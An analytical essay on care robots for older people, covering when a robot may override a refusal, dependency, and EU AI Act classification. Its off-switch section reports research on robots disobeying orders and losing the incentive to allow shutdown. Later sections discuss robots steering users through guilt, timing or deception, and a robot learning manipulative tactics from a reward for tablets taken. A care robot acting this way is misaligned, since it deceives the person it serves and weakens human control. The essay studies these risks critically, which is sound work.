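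For missed medicine, they suggest a sensor that alerts the user instead of a remote carer. Edith would hear that her tablet was still in the box and could then decide whether to take it. They also suggest that competent users may be entitled to decide what counts as an emergency. This goes much further than the Andersons' robot, which uses the overseer's estimates to determine when a refusal has become dangerous.

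Yet the framework allows more interference than you would expect from its ranking. Sorell and Draper accept that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. They also think a robot could refuse tasks that the user could reasonably do alone, especially if the user agreed to this when the robot arrived. Prior agreement makes such a refusal less paternalistic. But someone who agreed in spring to fetch her own drinks may have a bad hip by autumn, and her present request is then better evidence of what she needs than her earlier agreement.

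Draper and Sorell used the focus groups to compare this framework with the views of older people and carers. Participants mostly put autonomy first, except when there was serious danger. One older person in France said, "if they say no it should be no, shouldn't it?" In another fictional case, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. He does not want the robot to alert his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days.

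The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help whatever Louis wanted. Participants looked for compromises. A Dutch care worker suggested an alarm only if he had stayed in the same place for ten minutes, and others would have let him choose whom the robot called. But they mostly would not have let him turn the alarm off altogether. Older people tended to think that the person's wishes should prevail if no compromise was possible, while professional carers were less willing to make concessions. One care worker would have told Louis that the alert was the "bare minimum" for continued support at home.

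These results show which arguments people find convincing, but not how common each view is. The researchers designed the cases to bring out conflicts between their six values, and Louis's case includes a vivid account of what went wrong. People might have been more relaxed about a man who had fallen 50 times and got up every time.

Draper and Sorell extend the result to medicines. They suggest that a robot should by default alert someone if missed doses become dangerous, though they recognise that this could deny the user a freedom other competent adults have. But a readiness to call for help after a long fall only weakly supports reporting a refused tablet. Louis may be unable to reach a phone, so an alarm can give him back a choice he has lost. Edith can ring her doctor whenever she likes, so an email sent against her wishes only takes a choice away from her.

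### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper conclude that others may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the long term. They say little about how this would work, but the idea is plausible. A disabling stroke could leave Edith unable to live at home, speak clearly or decide how to spend her day. If a few minutes of pressure each morning prevented that, she might have more control over her life.

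But almost any restriction passes this test. Suppose one missed tablet raises the chance of a disabling stroke by 1 in 100,000, and the stroke would deprive Edith of ten years of running her own life. Her expected loss is ten years divided by 100,000, or about 53 minutes. A robot that nagged her for ten minutes would therefore protect more autonomy than it took away. The same calculation could justify keeping her indoors on an icy day, locking away the biscuits or sending her to bed at ten.

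To avoid this, the argument should be limited to cases where the future loss is both likely and serious, and where the restriction would greatly reduce it. The restriction should also be brief, because a person whom a robot overrules every day for the sake of her later autonomy may die before she can exercise it.

Skipping one tablet is too unlikely to cause serious harm to justify pressuring Edith. Stopping the tablets for good is more serious. If it raised the chance of a disabling stroke by 1 in 20, the expected loss would be six months of self-government, and someone should make sure Edith understands this. But the calculation treats autonomy as a quantity that other people may save up for her. Competent adults often trade future years for present pleasures, such as smoking or climbing mountains, and Edith may reasonably prefer clear-headed mornings now to better odds of a long old age.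 The case for pressure is much stronger when she has asked for it herself, perhaps because she knows she skips tablets when in a bad mood and regrets it later.

Jenkins and Draper also defend some limits for the sake of carers, whose interests they think the literature neglects. If Louis gambles away his savings, his family may have to deal with the debts. Limits set for this reason protect other people from the consequences of his choices, so they are not paternalistic. Carers' interests can also support a fair agreement about who does what after a fall. It would be dishonest, though, to present a restriction that mainly spares his family trouble as being for Louis's own good.

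### When the robot's estimate contradicts the person's words

When a robot anticipates a person's needs, the evidence from what she says may conflict with what its software infers she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this conflict with a simple mathematical model. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain how much it is worth to a human. It can act at once, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

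If the human always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad. Uncertainty about what she wants therefore gives a robot designed to serve her a reason to leave its off switch alone.

People do not always judge correctly, however. Suppose Edith has skipped her tablets all week, and the robot could tell her doctor. This is worth +10 if it would serve her by her own standards and −10 if it would not. From her past behaviour, the software puts the probability that it would serve her at 0.6. If she judges rightly with probability q, the expected values are:

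- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- ask her and do what she says: 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4

If her judgement is perfect (q = 1), asking is worth 6, compared with 2 for acting. In general, asking is worth 10q − 4, so the robot overrides her when it estimates that q is below 0.6. This threshold equals the software's confidence in the action because, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot overrides her whenever it rates its own judgement above hers. If it were 95% confident, it would overrule someone it expected to be right nine times in ten.

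Whether the doctor is told therefore depends on q, the robot's estimate of Edith's competence. If the software puts q at 0.65, her "no" keeps the matter private, but at 0.55 the doctor gets an email, even though her words, her reasons and the tablets are the same. The law presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, but this calculation includes no such presumption.

The estimate can also be wrong through no fault of Edith's. Suppose she judges rightly 70% of the time, but the robot confuses her yes and no in 30% of cases because she speaks softly. The answers it registers are then right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, which is below the threshold, so she looks incompetent because the robot misheard her. A designer could make this worse by counting refusals of "good" suggestions as evidence of poor judgement, because each time Edith disagreed with the robot,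 it would give her next disagreement less weight.

In the model so far, Edith's answer counts only as information about what is good for her. If being heard is itself worth 3, asking is worth 10q − 1, and the threshold falls to 0.3. The robot would then overrule her only if it thought she was more than 70% likely to be wrong. If being heard is worth 6 or more, the robot never overrules her. Someone has to choose this number, and people who think competent adults have a right to refuse would object to treating that right as a number at all, since a large enough benefit could always outweigh it.

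Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Many users of care robots are between these two cases, with good judgement about some things and poor judgement about others, so it makes no sense to give a person a single value of q.

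*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what she wants and knows her to be irrational. But a designer can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the model, which matters in a home full of sensors. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot can learn about her preferences in other ways, it may have less reason to wait for her answer.

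In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine a robot that learns what a person values from her orders. They prove that if she sometimes gives orders that do not suit her own preferences, the best such robot serves her better on average than one that always obeys, and that it must sometimes disobey to do so. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned more, until it followed only the orders it calculated were best for her.

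This proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. When the model instead included irrelevant things, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that always followed orders.

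Edith's case shows why omissions from a robot's model are dangerous. Suppose the model includes her risk of a stroke and the effort of swallowing a tablet, but not light-headedness. The robot then treats her refusals as mistakes, and the more confident it is in its model, the less weight it gives them. If no set of preferences in the model could make refusing the best choice, the robot would never follow her refusal, however often she repeated it.

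Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and calculate how often its model would have matched a first order from the person. If mismatches are frequent, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. This conclusion is especially convincing for care robots, because much of what matters to people, such as pride, habit or dislike of a taste, does not show up in sensor data.

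### Steering without an open override

A robot can steer Edith's choice without contradicting her. If it brings up the tablet just after she has watched a programme about strokes, or late at night when she is too tired to argue, she may say yes. The log would record her agreement, although the robot had strongly influenced it. In terms of the off-switch game, her answer no longer gives independent information about what she wants, so deferring to it protects her much less.

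A robot can also use timing fairly. A professional carer in the focus groups suggested that Marie should be able to move her exercise sessions so they did not clash with other things she wanted to do. The robot would still use timing to get her to exercise, but Marie would know about the timing and control it.

Draper and Sorell criticise the cheerful "let's do it together" approach because it often treats a refusal as childish stubbornness. An offer to walk with someone addresses her reason for staying at home if she is afraid of tripping in the park, but not if she dislikes walking in the rain. They think this approach may always be patronising from a robot, which cannot appreciate the purpose of the activity. Adults persuade one another by giving reasons and taking the other person's reasons seriously. For Edith, that means talking about her light-headedness, and perhaps suggesting that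 she ask her doctor about a different tablet or a bedtime dose.

A robot can also influence a person through guilt. Engineers in the project that Sorell and Draper worked on gave a robot a simple face on a tablet screen, which they called an "empathic mask". It could show "worry" about the user, or "displeasure" when she was impatient. The mask was meant to help isolated people keep up their social skills, and Sorell and Draper think this might be a therapeutic benefit even if the user doesn't like it much. The same face would be more troubling if it looked hurt whenever Edith refused a pill, because she might swallow the pill to comfort a robot that isn't actually hurt.

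Outright deception goes further. The focus groups discussed Frank, who is 89 and doesn't want to join an online fishing forum. A French participant proposed opening it on the robot and pretending to have pressed the wrong button, because "sometimes you have to use fair means and foul". This trick is fairly harmless, since Frank can look at the forum and still say no. Telling Edith that her tablet is a vitamin, or hiding it in her yoghurt, overrides her refusal as completely as force would, and she can't object because she doesn't know what she is taking.

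A useful test of a robot's method of persuasion is whether it would still work if the robot explained it to the person. "I ask after breakfast because you usually remember better then" easily passes this test, but "I look sad because you are more likely to give in" fails it. Designers need to apply the test to what the software learns as well as to what they write. If they reward a robot for every tablet taken, it could learn to use a sad face or a late-night request because that works best, even though no one intended it.

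Draper and Sorell conclude that a persuasive robot may be preferable to a persistent one. Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade or negotiate as a human carer does, and wanted a person to do it. Conversational software has improved a lot since those discussions, so a robot may now be able to discuss Edith's reasons with her, but it may also be better at finding words that make her give in.

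### Overriding a refusal in an emergency

Suppose the robot finds Edith on the kitchen floor. Her speech is slurred, one side of her face droops, and she tells it not to call anyone.

The case for calling an ambulance is very strong. Edith is probably having a stroke, which can damage the abilities she needs to make this decision, and treatment works best within hours. The robot can't tell whether her refusal is competent. Sorell and Draper use this argument for a more extreme request, in which someone tells a lifting robot to drop them from a balcony. They argue that the robot should not comply even if the request is competent, because it would normally have no way of knowing that. Calling also leaves the final decision to people. Paramedics can examine Edith and talk to her, and she can still refuse treatment if she is able to decide. As with María, who refused a monitoring robot after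 her stroke, wrongly calling for help would usually do far less harm than wrongly failing to call.

The earlier calculation also supports this. Suppose the probability that acting would serve her is still 0.6 and an unwanted call still costs 10, but a wanted call is now worth 100. Acting at once is then worth 56 and asking is worth 64q − 4, so the robot overrides anyone whose judgement it rates below about 0.94. That is reasonable for a stroke, but it also means that once software labels something an emergency, the robot will override almost anyone who refuses, so it matters a great deal whether the label is right.

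When a fall alarm goes off and the person says "I'm fine", their answer is usually better evidence than the alarm. Fall detectors can raise dozens of false alarms for every real fall. If a robot with such a detector ignored everyone who said they were fine, most of the people it overruled would be right. People who expect a robot to overrule them may also unplug it or refuse to have one, and then it can't call for help even for someone who would have wanted it. Jenkins and Draper warn of such refusals if control is taken away from older people.

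The most serious objection is that a refusal may be real and settled. Edith may have spent months in hospital after an earlier stroke and decided, while she was well, that she would rather die at home than go back. A mistaken call could do her great harm, because the crew may not know what she decided and may take her to the hospital she wanted to avoid. By the time someone finds out, she may be unable to object.

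On balance, the robot should call if it has direct signs of danger to Edith's life and no record of an earlier refusal. These conditions don't justify using force, and one skipped tablet doesn't justify emailing her doctor. But if Edith discussed going to hospital with her doctor last year and wrote down her decision, the robot's designers and her carers could have made sure that the robot had it. They can't justify the call by saying that the robot had no way of knowing what she wanted.

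## Does help given in advance make people more dependent?

A robot can respect every refusal and still leave its user worse off, if its help comes so reliably that she stops doing things she could do for herself. People usually call this dependency, but they use the word for at least four different things. Two of them are losing a skill, such as sorting one's own tablets, and becoming so attached to the robot that it is heartbreaking when it stops working, and either can happen without the other.

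| Kind of dependency | Example | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill through disuse | He used to remember his tablets, but now forgets them when the robot is off | Tests of what he can do unaided before and after months of help, and the same tests for similar people without a robot |
| Losing confidence in one's own judgment | He remembers them, but won't take them until the robot confirms the time | His ratings of how capable he feels, and how often he checks when he was right anyway |
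| Emotional attachment | He misses the robot's company | Interviews and measures of mood, both while he has the robot and after it has gone |
| Reliance on a company's service | The reminders stop because the maker has closed | A test of what still works without the maker's servers, staff and updates |

Without a comparison group, it is hard to measure how much skill loss a robot causes, because people with dementia lose skills anyway. Suppose people with a robot go from remembering 80% of their tablets unaided to 60% over a year, while similar people without one go from 80% to 65%. The robot would then account for about 5 of the 20 percentage points lost, though a family that saw only its own father's decline would probably blame the robot for all 20.

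Help given before a person acts removes the chance to act unaided, and it can hide a decline in ability. Suppose a man would remember his eight o'clock tablet on 18 days out of 30. If a robot reminds him at five to eight every day, he takes all 30 tablets but never has the chance to remember one himself. If the robot waits until half past eight and reminds him only when the box is still shut, he remembers 18 himself and still takes all 30, assuming that he responds to the reminders and the delay does no harm. His family would also notice if the 18 fell to ten, whereas with the early reminder his memory for tablets could fail completely without anyone knowing.

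### What nursing homes showed before robots

Psychologists studied dependency in nursing homes long before robots were used there. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment, at a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and published it as *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and residents on another that the staff were responsible for them. The first group could make choices, and each resident had a plant to look after. For the second group, the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

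The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others, and their general sense of wellbeing improved. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, their average happiness rose from 6.31 a week before the talk to 6.65 three weeks after it. On the other floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84.

Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months. Nurses' ratings and health measures still favoured the first group, and fewer of its members had died (7 out of 47, compared with 13 out of 44). The difference in deaths made the study famous, but the original calculation was wrong. The journal published a correction in 1978, which lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74 (Green, 2014). If the treatment had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 times in 100, which is weaker evidence than psychologists normally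 accept. The same counts give a 95% confidence interval for the comparison group's odds of dying that runs from slightly lower than the first group's to almost seven times higher.

Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors at random, and there were only two, so a better nurse on one of them could have produced the same pattern. No correction can fix this weakness in the design.

The comparison floor resembles life with a well-meaning robot that sees to everything. But the experiment combined a speech, some choices and a plant, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Its main measures concerned mood and activity, not skills, so it is better evidence about confidence than about disuse, though still indirect. A later study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, used a more direct measure, in which 14 residents in each group reported how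 competent they felt. For robots, the experiment gives a modest reason to leave small decisions to the user, even when the robot could make them equally well.

Richard Schulz ran an experiment that is more directly relevant to what happens when a robot is taken away. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups, and students visited three of them over two months. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, another knew the times in advance, and a third had visits without warning. The residents who could control or predict the visits did better on measures of health and activity. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended, the two groups that had benefited had declined in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed about the same.

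With about ten people in each group, this could be partly chance. Predicting the visits had also helped about as much as controlling them, so losing a reliable visitor may have mattered as much as losing control. The result is still a plausible warning about robots, because a research team does something very similar when it lends someone a reliable companion for two months and then takes it away. One likely reason the Connecticut residents kept their gains is that they could go on making choices after the psychologists left, whereas Schulz's residents controlled only the visits, which stopped.

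Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how everyday help might produce dependency. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days and recorded 1,428 actions. The residents mostly did things for themselves, but the staff mostly acted in ways that supported dependence. Staff usually supported dependent behavior when it occurred, and even when residents did something independently, staff supported dependence more often than independence. For example, a staff member might take over dressing a woman who had already put one arm in her sleeve.

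A replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Staff and other people consistently supported residents who behaved dependently in washing or dressing, but did not respond at all to those who managed by themselves. The pattern was similar regardless of the residents' sex, health or length of stay. Staff took over in one study and ignored people in the other, but in both, residents gained more by waiting for help than by washing themselves.

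Observing the order of events can't prove that the staff's behaviour caused the dependence, since staff may have been helping people who needed it. Rogers, Holm and colleagues (1999), in *Improving Morning Care Routines of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, tested this by changing the care. Their 84 participants lived in five homes in Pittsburgh and had severe dementia, scoring an average of about 6 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking. The researchers observed five days of usual care, then five days in which carers followed a programme designed to draw out whatever skills each resident still had. During the programme's first five days, residents spent more of the time taking part in their own dressing and were less disruptive. These gains lasted through three more weeks of the programme.

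The study had no separate control group, but people this ill rarely improve by themselves within a week. They are also unlikely to have relearned how to dress in five days, so Rogers and colleagues concluded that usual care had been causing "excess disabilities" on top of those caused by dementia. This is fairly hopeful, because some skills that seem lost may come back quickly once people have the chance to use them. Someone who seems unable to manage without a robot may therefore need a few unhurried mornings to try before anyone can tell whether they can.

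Baltes's findings apply only partly to robots, because her residents presumably valued attention from people more than they would value a machine's. A robot also doesn't need to rush to the next room, so it could wait while someone struggles with a button. But designers can easily reproduce the pattern she found. UNH's microwave routine sends the robot over when someone stands still for too long, and as far as UNH describes it, nothing happens when the person heats their lunch without trouble. A person who enjoys the robot's company can therefore get it by hesitating.

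### What robot studies have measured

No published study seems to have measured what people could do unaided before and after months of help from a robot. Leineweber and colleagues found that some writers expect robots to make people more dependent in everyday life, while others expect robots to help them keep living independently, but without such measurements both expectations are guesses.

Users' own accounts can't settle the question either. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, 63, who exercises more, stays hydrated and remembers her ten medications since installing ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, in February 2025. These are real benefits, but she might miss half the medications if ElliQ broke, or she might now know the routine by heart and no longer need the reminders. To find out, someone would have to switch off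 the reminders for a few days while a nurse monitored her medications.

Some researchers are trying to design against disuse. Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *Assist-As-Needed*, borrowed a principle from occupational therapy, which is to give people the least help that will get them through a task. They programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, to help people with dementia take their medicine at three levels:

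1. **A spoken reminder**, for someone who only forgets. The robot says that it is time for the medicine and leaves the rest to the person.
2. **Speech and gestures**, for someone who also mislays things. The robot turns its head towards the pill bottle and points at it.
3. **Full guidance**, for someone who can no longer follow the steps. The robot leads the person to the bottle, points, and gives one instruction at a time, such as opening the bottle, taking the pills and drinking some water. After each step it asks for confirmation, and it offers to repeat the instruction if there is no answer.

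The robot is meant to move up a level only when the one below isn't enough. To find the bottle, it drives to places marked on a map and searches each with a camera. A language model, GPT-4o, conducts the conversation.

The test involved 12 healthy adults in a university laboratory, nine of them in their twenties. Six said they were familiar with dementia care, and they were apparently the "dementia care stakeholders". Each person had to find an empty pill bottle in a cluttered room and open it. In one round the robot stayed passive unless asked for a spoken hint, and in the other it gave full guidance.

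| Measure | Hints on request | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the bottle | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| Exchanges with the robot | 3 | 5.5 |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 | 20.2 | 13.9 |

The participants also rated the system easy to use, with an average score of 83 out of 100. But they did the round with full guidance second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, even though the researchers moved the bottle between rounds. The workload was low both times because finding a bottle is easy for a healthy 25-year-old, and Gangaraju and colleagues do not assume that the results apply to people with dementia.

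The larger problem for the question of dependency is that the experiment didn't test graded help. It compared something close to the lowest level of help with the highest, skipped the middle level, and never had the robot judge how much help a person needed. The paper includes a plan to assess perceived autonomy but reports no scores for it. Speed is also a poor measure of a system like this. People will nearly always find a bottle faster if a robot takes them to it, so a designer who judged the robot by speed would give everyone full guidance and never reduce it.

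The participants decided when help began by pressing a button on the robot's screen. Some found the recording buttons confusing, so the researchers plan to replace them with a spoken command or a sensor that reacts when someone comes close. They also tracked participants' gaze with special glasses, because someone who stares at the bottle without picking it up may be confused, and they want a later version to prompt people when this happens. A person with dementia may well find these triggers easier than a button. But a proximity or gaze trigger would start the help before she asks for it, and someone looking at a bottle may just be reading the label.

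### Attachment and the end of the service

Attachment to a robot isn't harmful in itself, any more than attachment to a cat is. Fortune (2023) describes a widow called Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without her robot, ElliQ. When she fell and called out, ElliQ rang a neighbour and then her daughter in another state. Elicati was shaken but unhurt. By then she relied on the robot both for comfort and for getting help, and she was probably better off for it.

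ElliQ's makers seem aware of the risk. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analysed documents written by and for the team that develops the robot, and found that its guiding principles include supporting the user's relationships and preventing overdependence on the robot. This shows what the team intends, but not whether it succeeds. ElliQ is also designed to be part of the user's day from the start. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one user, Anthony Niemiec, whose robot asks him every morning how he slept and may suggest a workout. If it stopped, he would lose part of his morning routine.

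The best-documented shutdown is that of Moxie, a robot made by the American company Embodied to support children's development, especially that of children with social and emotional difficulties. In December 2024 a backer withdrew and Embodied announced that it was closing. Moxie depended on the company's cloud services and would stop working without them, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. The robot had cost $800, and there were no refunds, except perhaps for people who had ordered in the previous 30 days.

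Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes an adult owner who filmed what she thought might be her last conversation with Moxie. She told the robot she loved it. Moxie replied that it loved her too and asked whether she had a special memory to share before they said goodbye.

The servers shut down on 30 January 2025. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*, a project called OpenMoxie now lets owners run some of the robot's activities from their own computers, but only if they had installed a particular update before the shutdown. Many owners may have missed the update or found the setup too difficult. An 85-year-old living alone would probably have needed help.

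In a case study of the Moxie shutdown, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often carefully design the first weeks with a robot so that people bond with it, but give far less attention to how the relationship ends. This seems right, and the omission is odd because every robot eventually stops working. A company could at least tell buyers how long it guarantees the service and have the robot prepare them for its end.

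The same kind of failure could do more harm to someone who depends on a care robot. RoBoHoN, the small robot that lived with five women in Japan, also sent speech through its manufacturer's servers. If a robot's reminders depend on such servers and the manufacturer goes bankrupt, a person with dementia may not notice that the reminders have stopped. If she has lost skills through disuse, that loss becomes dangerous on the day the company closes, and she loses the robot's companionship at the same time. Leineweber and colleagues list the loss of a useful robot as a hazard in its own right.

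### Why depending on others can be good

Many disability scholars and care ethicists would say that much of this worry rests on a mistaken ideal of self-sufficiency, because everyone relies on other people. Hardly anyone asks whether taking the lift has weakened their ability to climb stairs. On this view, which fits the idea of relational autonomy, people start calling help "dependency" when the recipient is old or disabled. They also tend to value skills a therapist can score, such as dressing, over the things the person would rather be doing. A woman who has a carer button her shirt so that she can get to her painting class may become slower at doing up buttons and still think the help is worth it.

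Baltes, who had documented how staff encourage dependence, later made a similar argument with Carstensen. *The Process of Successful Ageing* (Baltes and Carstensen, 1996) describes three things people do to age well: they choose which goals matter most, find other means when the old ones fail, and work to get better at what they have chosen. An old marathon runner, for instance, might enter fewer and easier races, warm up for longer and change his diet. Handing a task to someone else is one of these other means, and they think it can, paradoxically, protect parts of life that would otherwise decline. They also say that nobody can predict what ageing well will look like for a particular person without knowing which goals matter to that person.

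They add that depending on others can bring a person company, while someone who strives for independence may end up isolated. This complicates the arguments both for and against care robots, since a robot that helps someone dress in a carer's place may also end the carer's visits.

However, the fact that everyone depends on others doesn't show that a particular kind of help is harmless. Baltes and Carstensen also write that many older people live in restrictive or overprotective surroundings where too little is expected of them. In Pittsburgh, carers dressed residents who had not chosen to give up dressing so that they could paint. Within five days of different care, many residents showed they could do more.

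The worry about dependency is therefore justified when someone can still do a task, either wants to keep doing it or would be in danger if they couldn't, and gets help before they have had a chance to try. The tablet reminder at five to eight is an example if the man is proud of managing his own medicine. The defenders of dependence are right when someone has knowingly handed over a task they don't care about, or will lose the ability whatever anyone does. A man in the late stages of dementia gains little from struggling with a pill box every morning for practice.

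Their argument applies less well to lost confidence. The woman in the painting class can rely on help with her buttons and still trust her own judgment, but someone who no longer believes his own memory may find it hard to direct the help he gets or to notice when it is wrong. The second man in the Remindful trial had begun to doubt his memory because of his reminders. Baltes and Carstensen cite research suggesting that people with little faith in their own abilities see losses as threats, and that such beliefs affect how quickly people give up an activity. The man might therefore stop doing things he can still do well.

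The argument also does not make it safe to rely on a single company. People can depend on a plumber without much risk because there are other plumbers. A neighbour who has driven someone to church for years will usually give notice before she stops, and may help find another driver. When Embodied closed, it told Moxie's owners that the service would probably end within days.

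## What do laws and standards require?

Greta, an invented woman of 84, lives alone in Vienna with a robot that has wheels, an arm, a camera and a microphone. It analyses how she walks and sounds, predicts when she wants to get up from her chair, reminds her to take her pills, and alerts her daughter Hanna when something seems wrong. Several EU laws each cover some of the robot's functions, but no single law covers care robots as a whole. Which laws apply depends mainly on what data a function uses, what the manufacturer sells it for, and whether a family or an organisation runs the robot.

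### Emotions and intentions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, requires transparency about some others, and imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems, whose makers have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III doesn't include care robots, but it does include emotion recognition, which Article 3(39) defines as using biometric data to infer people's "emotions or intentions". Anticipatory assistance consists largely of inferring intentions, so regulators who read this definition broadly could treat care robots that anticipate needs as high-risk.

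The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, favour a broad reading. The Commission had been due to publish its guidance by 2 February and took comments on the draft until 23 June, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission acknowledges that even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

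In the draft, biometric data include anything that technical processing extracts from a person's body or behaviour, such as gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeat or brain signals. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can identify someone, but the AI Act has no such condition. Data about Greta's walk are therefore biometric under the Act even if the robot could never use them to identify her.

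Inferring Greta's mood from her voice is the clearest case. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate, and the Commission considers it irrelevant whether anyone else sees the results. AI companions that work through language are not high-risk as such, but the Commission warns that they could be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls. (The draft cites the wrong point of Annex III here, apparently by mistake.) Inferring mood from typed text does not involve biometric data, and the same is probably true of a transcript of what Greta said.

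Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a robot that detects them is not recognising emotions. But the same gait data can put it in another high-risk category, which covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including health. The Commission gives the example of a system that analyses patients' gait for early symptoms of disease and assigns each patient to a category, such as an early or advanced stage. Greta's robot does much the same if it flags "possible early Parkinson's". A label such as "high risk of falling" probably counts too, because it puts her in a category that reveals something about her health, but a record of her walking speed alone probably doesn't.

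The hardest function to classify is the prediction that Greta wants to get up. Suppose the robot sees her lean forward and put both hands on the armrests. The Act excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, but under the draft this exclusion no longer applies when a system uses them to infer an emotion or intention. On a literal reading, the robot's function therefore falls within the category if it concludes from these movements that she wants to stand, though not if it only detects them.

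There are good reasons to doubt that reading. None of the emotions listed in the Act's preamble, such as happiness and amusement, resembles wanting to stand up. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition concern moods, such as anger at a concert or frustration in a video game. Even in its example of a police camera that predicts a fight, the camera counts because it infers anger. The Commission also justifies the category partly on the grounds that the science of reading emotions is weak. That concern applies less to predicting that Greta wants to get up, because it is usually clear within seconds whether she did.

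The literal reading would also cover many of the systems that give disabled people more control. When someone steers a robot arm with an eye tracker or brain signals, the software infers from biometric data which cup they intend to pick up, as the user wants it to. Treating that arm like a camera that screens a crowd for aggression would be strange, but the Act does include the words "or intentions". Until the Commission or a court narrows them, a cautious manufacturer would have to assume that they apply.

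A robot that uses the time of day and Greta's past habits to predict when she will get up isn't using biometric data, so this part of the Act doesn't cover it.

| What the robot does | High-risk under Annex III? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Infers sadness from Greta's voice | Yes | It infers an emotion from biometric data |
| Infers sadness from a transcript | Probably not | Words alone are not biometric data |
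| Notices that she is tired or in pain | Probably not | These are physical states |
| Flags a possible disease from her gait | Yes | It infers a health category from biometric data |
| Rates her risk of falling from her gait | Probably | It does much the same, without a diagnosis |
| Predicts from her posture that she wants to get up | In doubt | "Intentions" may or may not include this |
| Predicts the same from the clock and her habits | No | It uses no biometric data |
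| Reminds her of her pills at eight | No | It follows a timetable |
| Alerts Hanna | Not by itself | It depends on the inference behind the alert |

Other entries in Annex III concern what people do with the robot's conclusions. They include software that ranks emergency calls to decide who gets an ambulance first, helps a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or helps an insurer set the price of health cover. An alert to Hanna is not on the list. If the city of Vienna bought a system designed to decide from robot logs who still qualified for home care, that system would probably be high-risk even if the robot was not.

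A manufacturer can't easily escape the category once a function falls into it. The Act exempts listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as a person's health, behaviour or movements. A robot that learns one woman's habits to predict her needs is almost certainly profiling her. Having Hanna confirm each alert would not change the classification. Nor could the manufacturer avoid it by selling the mood detector and the alert as separate products, because the Commission would assess connected modules as a whole.

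### The robot as a machine

AI can also become high-risk through product safety law if it meets two conditions set out by the European Commission. The AI must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws must require a third-party check of the product. Most smart home appliances fail the first condition because a fault causes only inconvenience. The Commission makes an exception for products whose failure could hurt someone, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them. For example, a smart thermostat that fails in January could be dangerous for Greta, even though it would only inconvenience most people.

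The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended rules, AI used only for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The software that stops the robot's arm before it hits Greta is clearly a safety component. A pill reminder might be one too, even though it assists the user, because a fault that makes it announce the same dose twice could harm her.

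The fall alert is harder to classify. It is meant to reduce harm to a person, which fits the new definition of a safety function. But the definition concerns a safety function "for that product", and the danger here comes from Greta's unsteady legs, not the robot.

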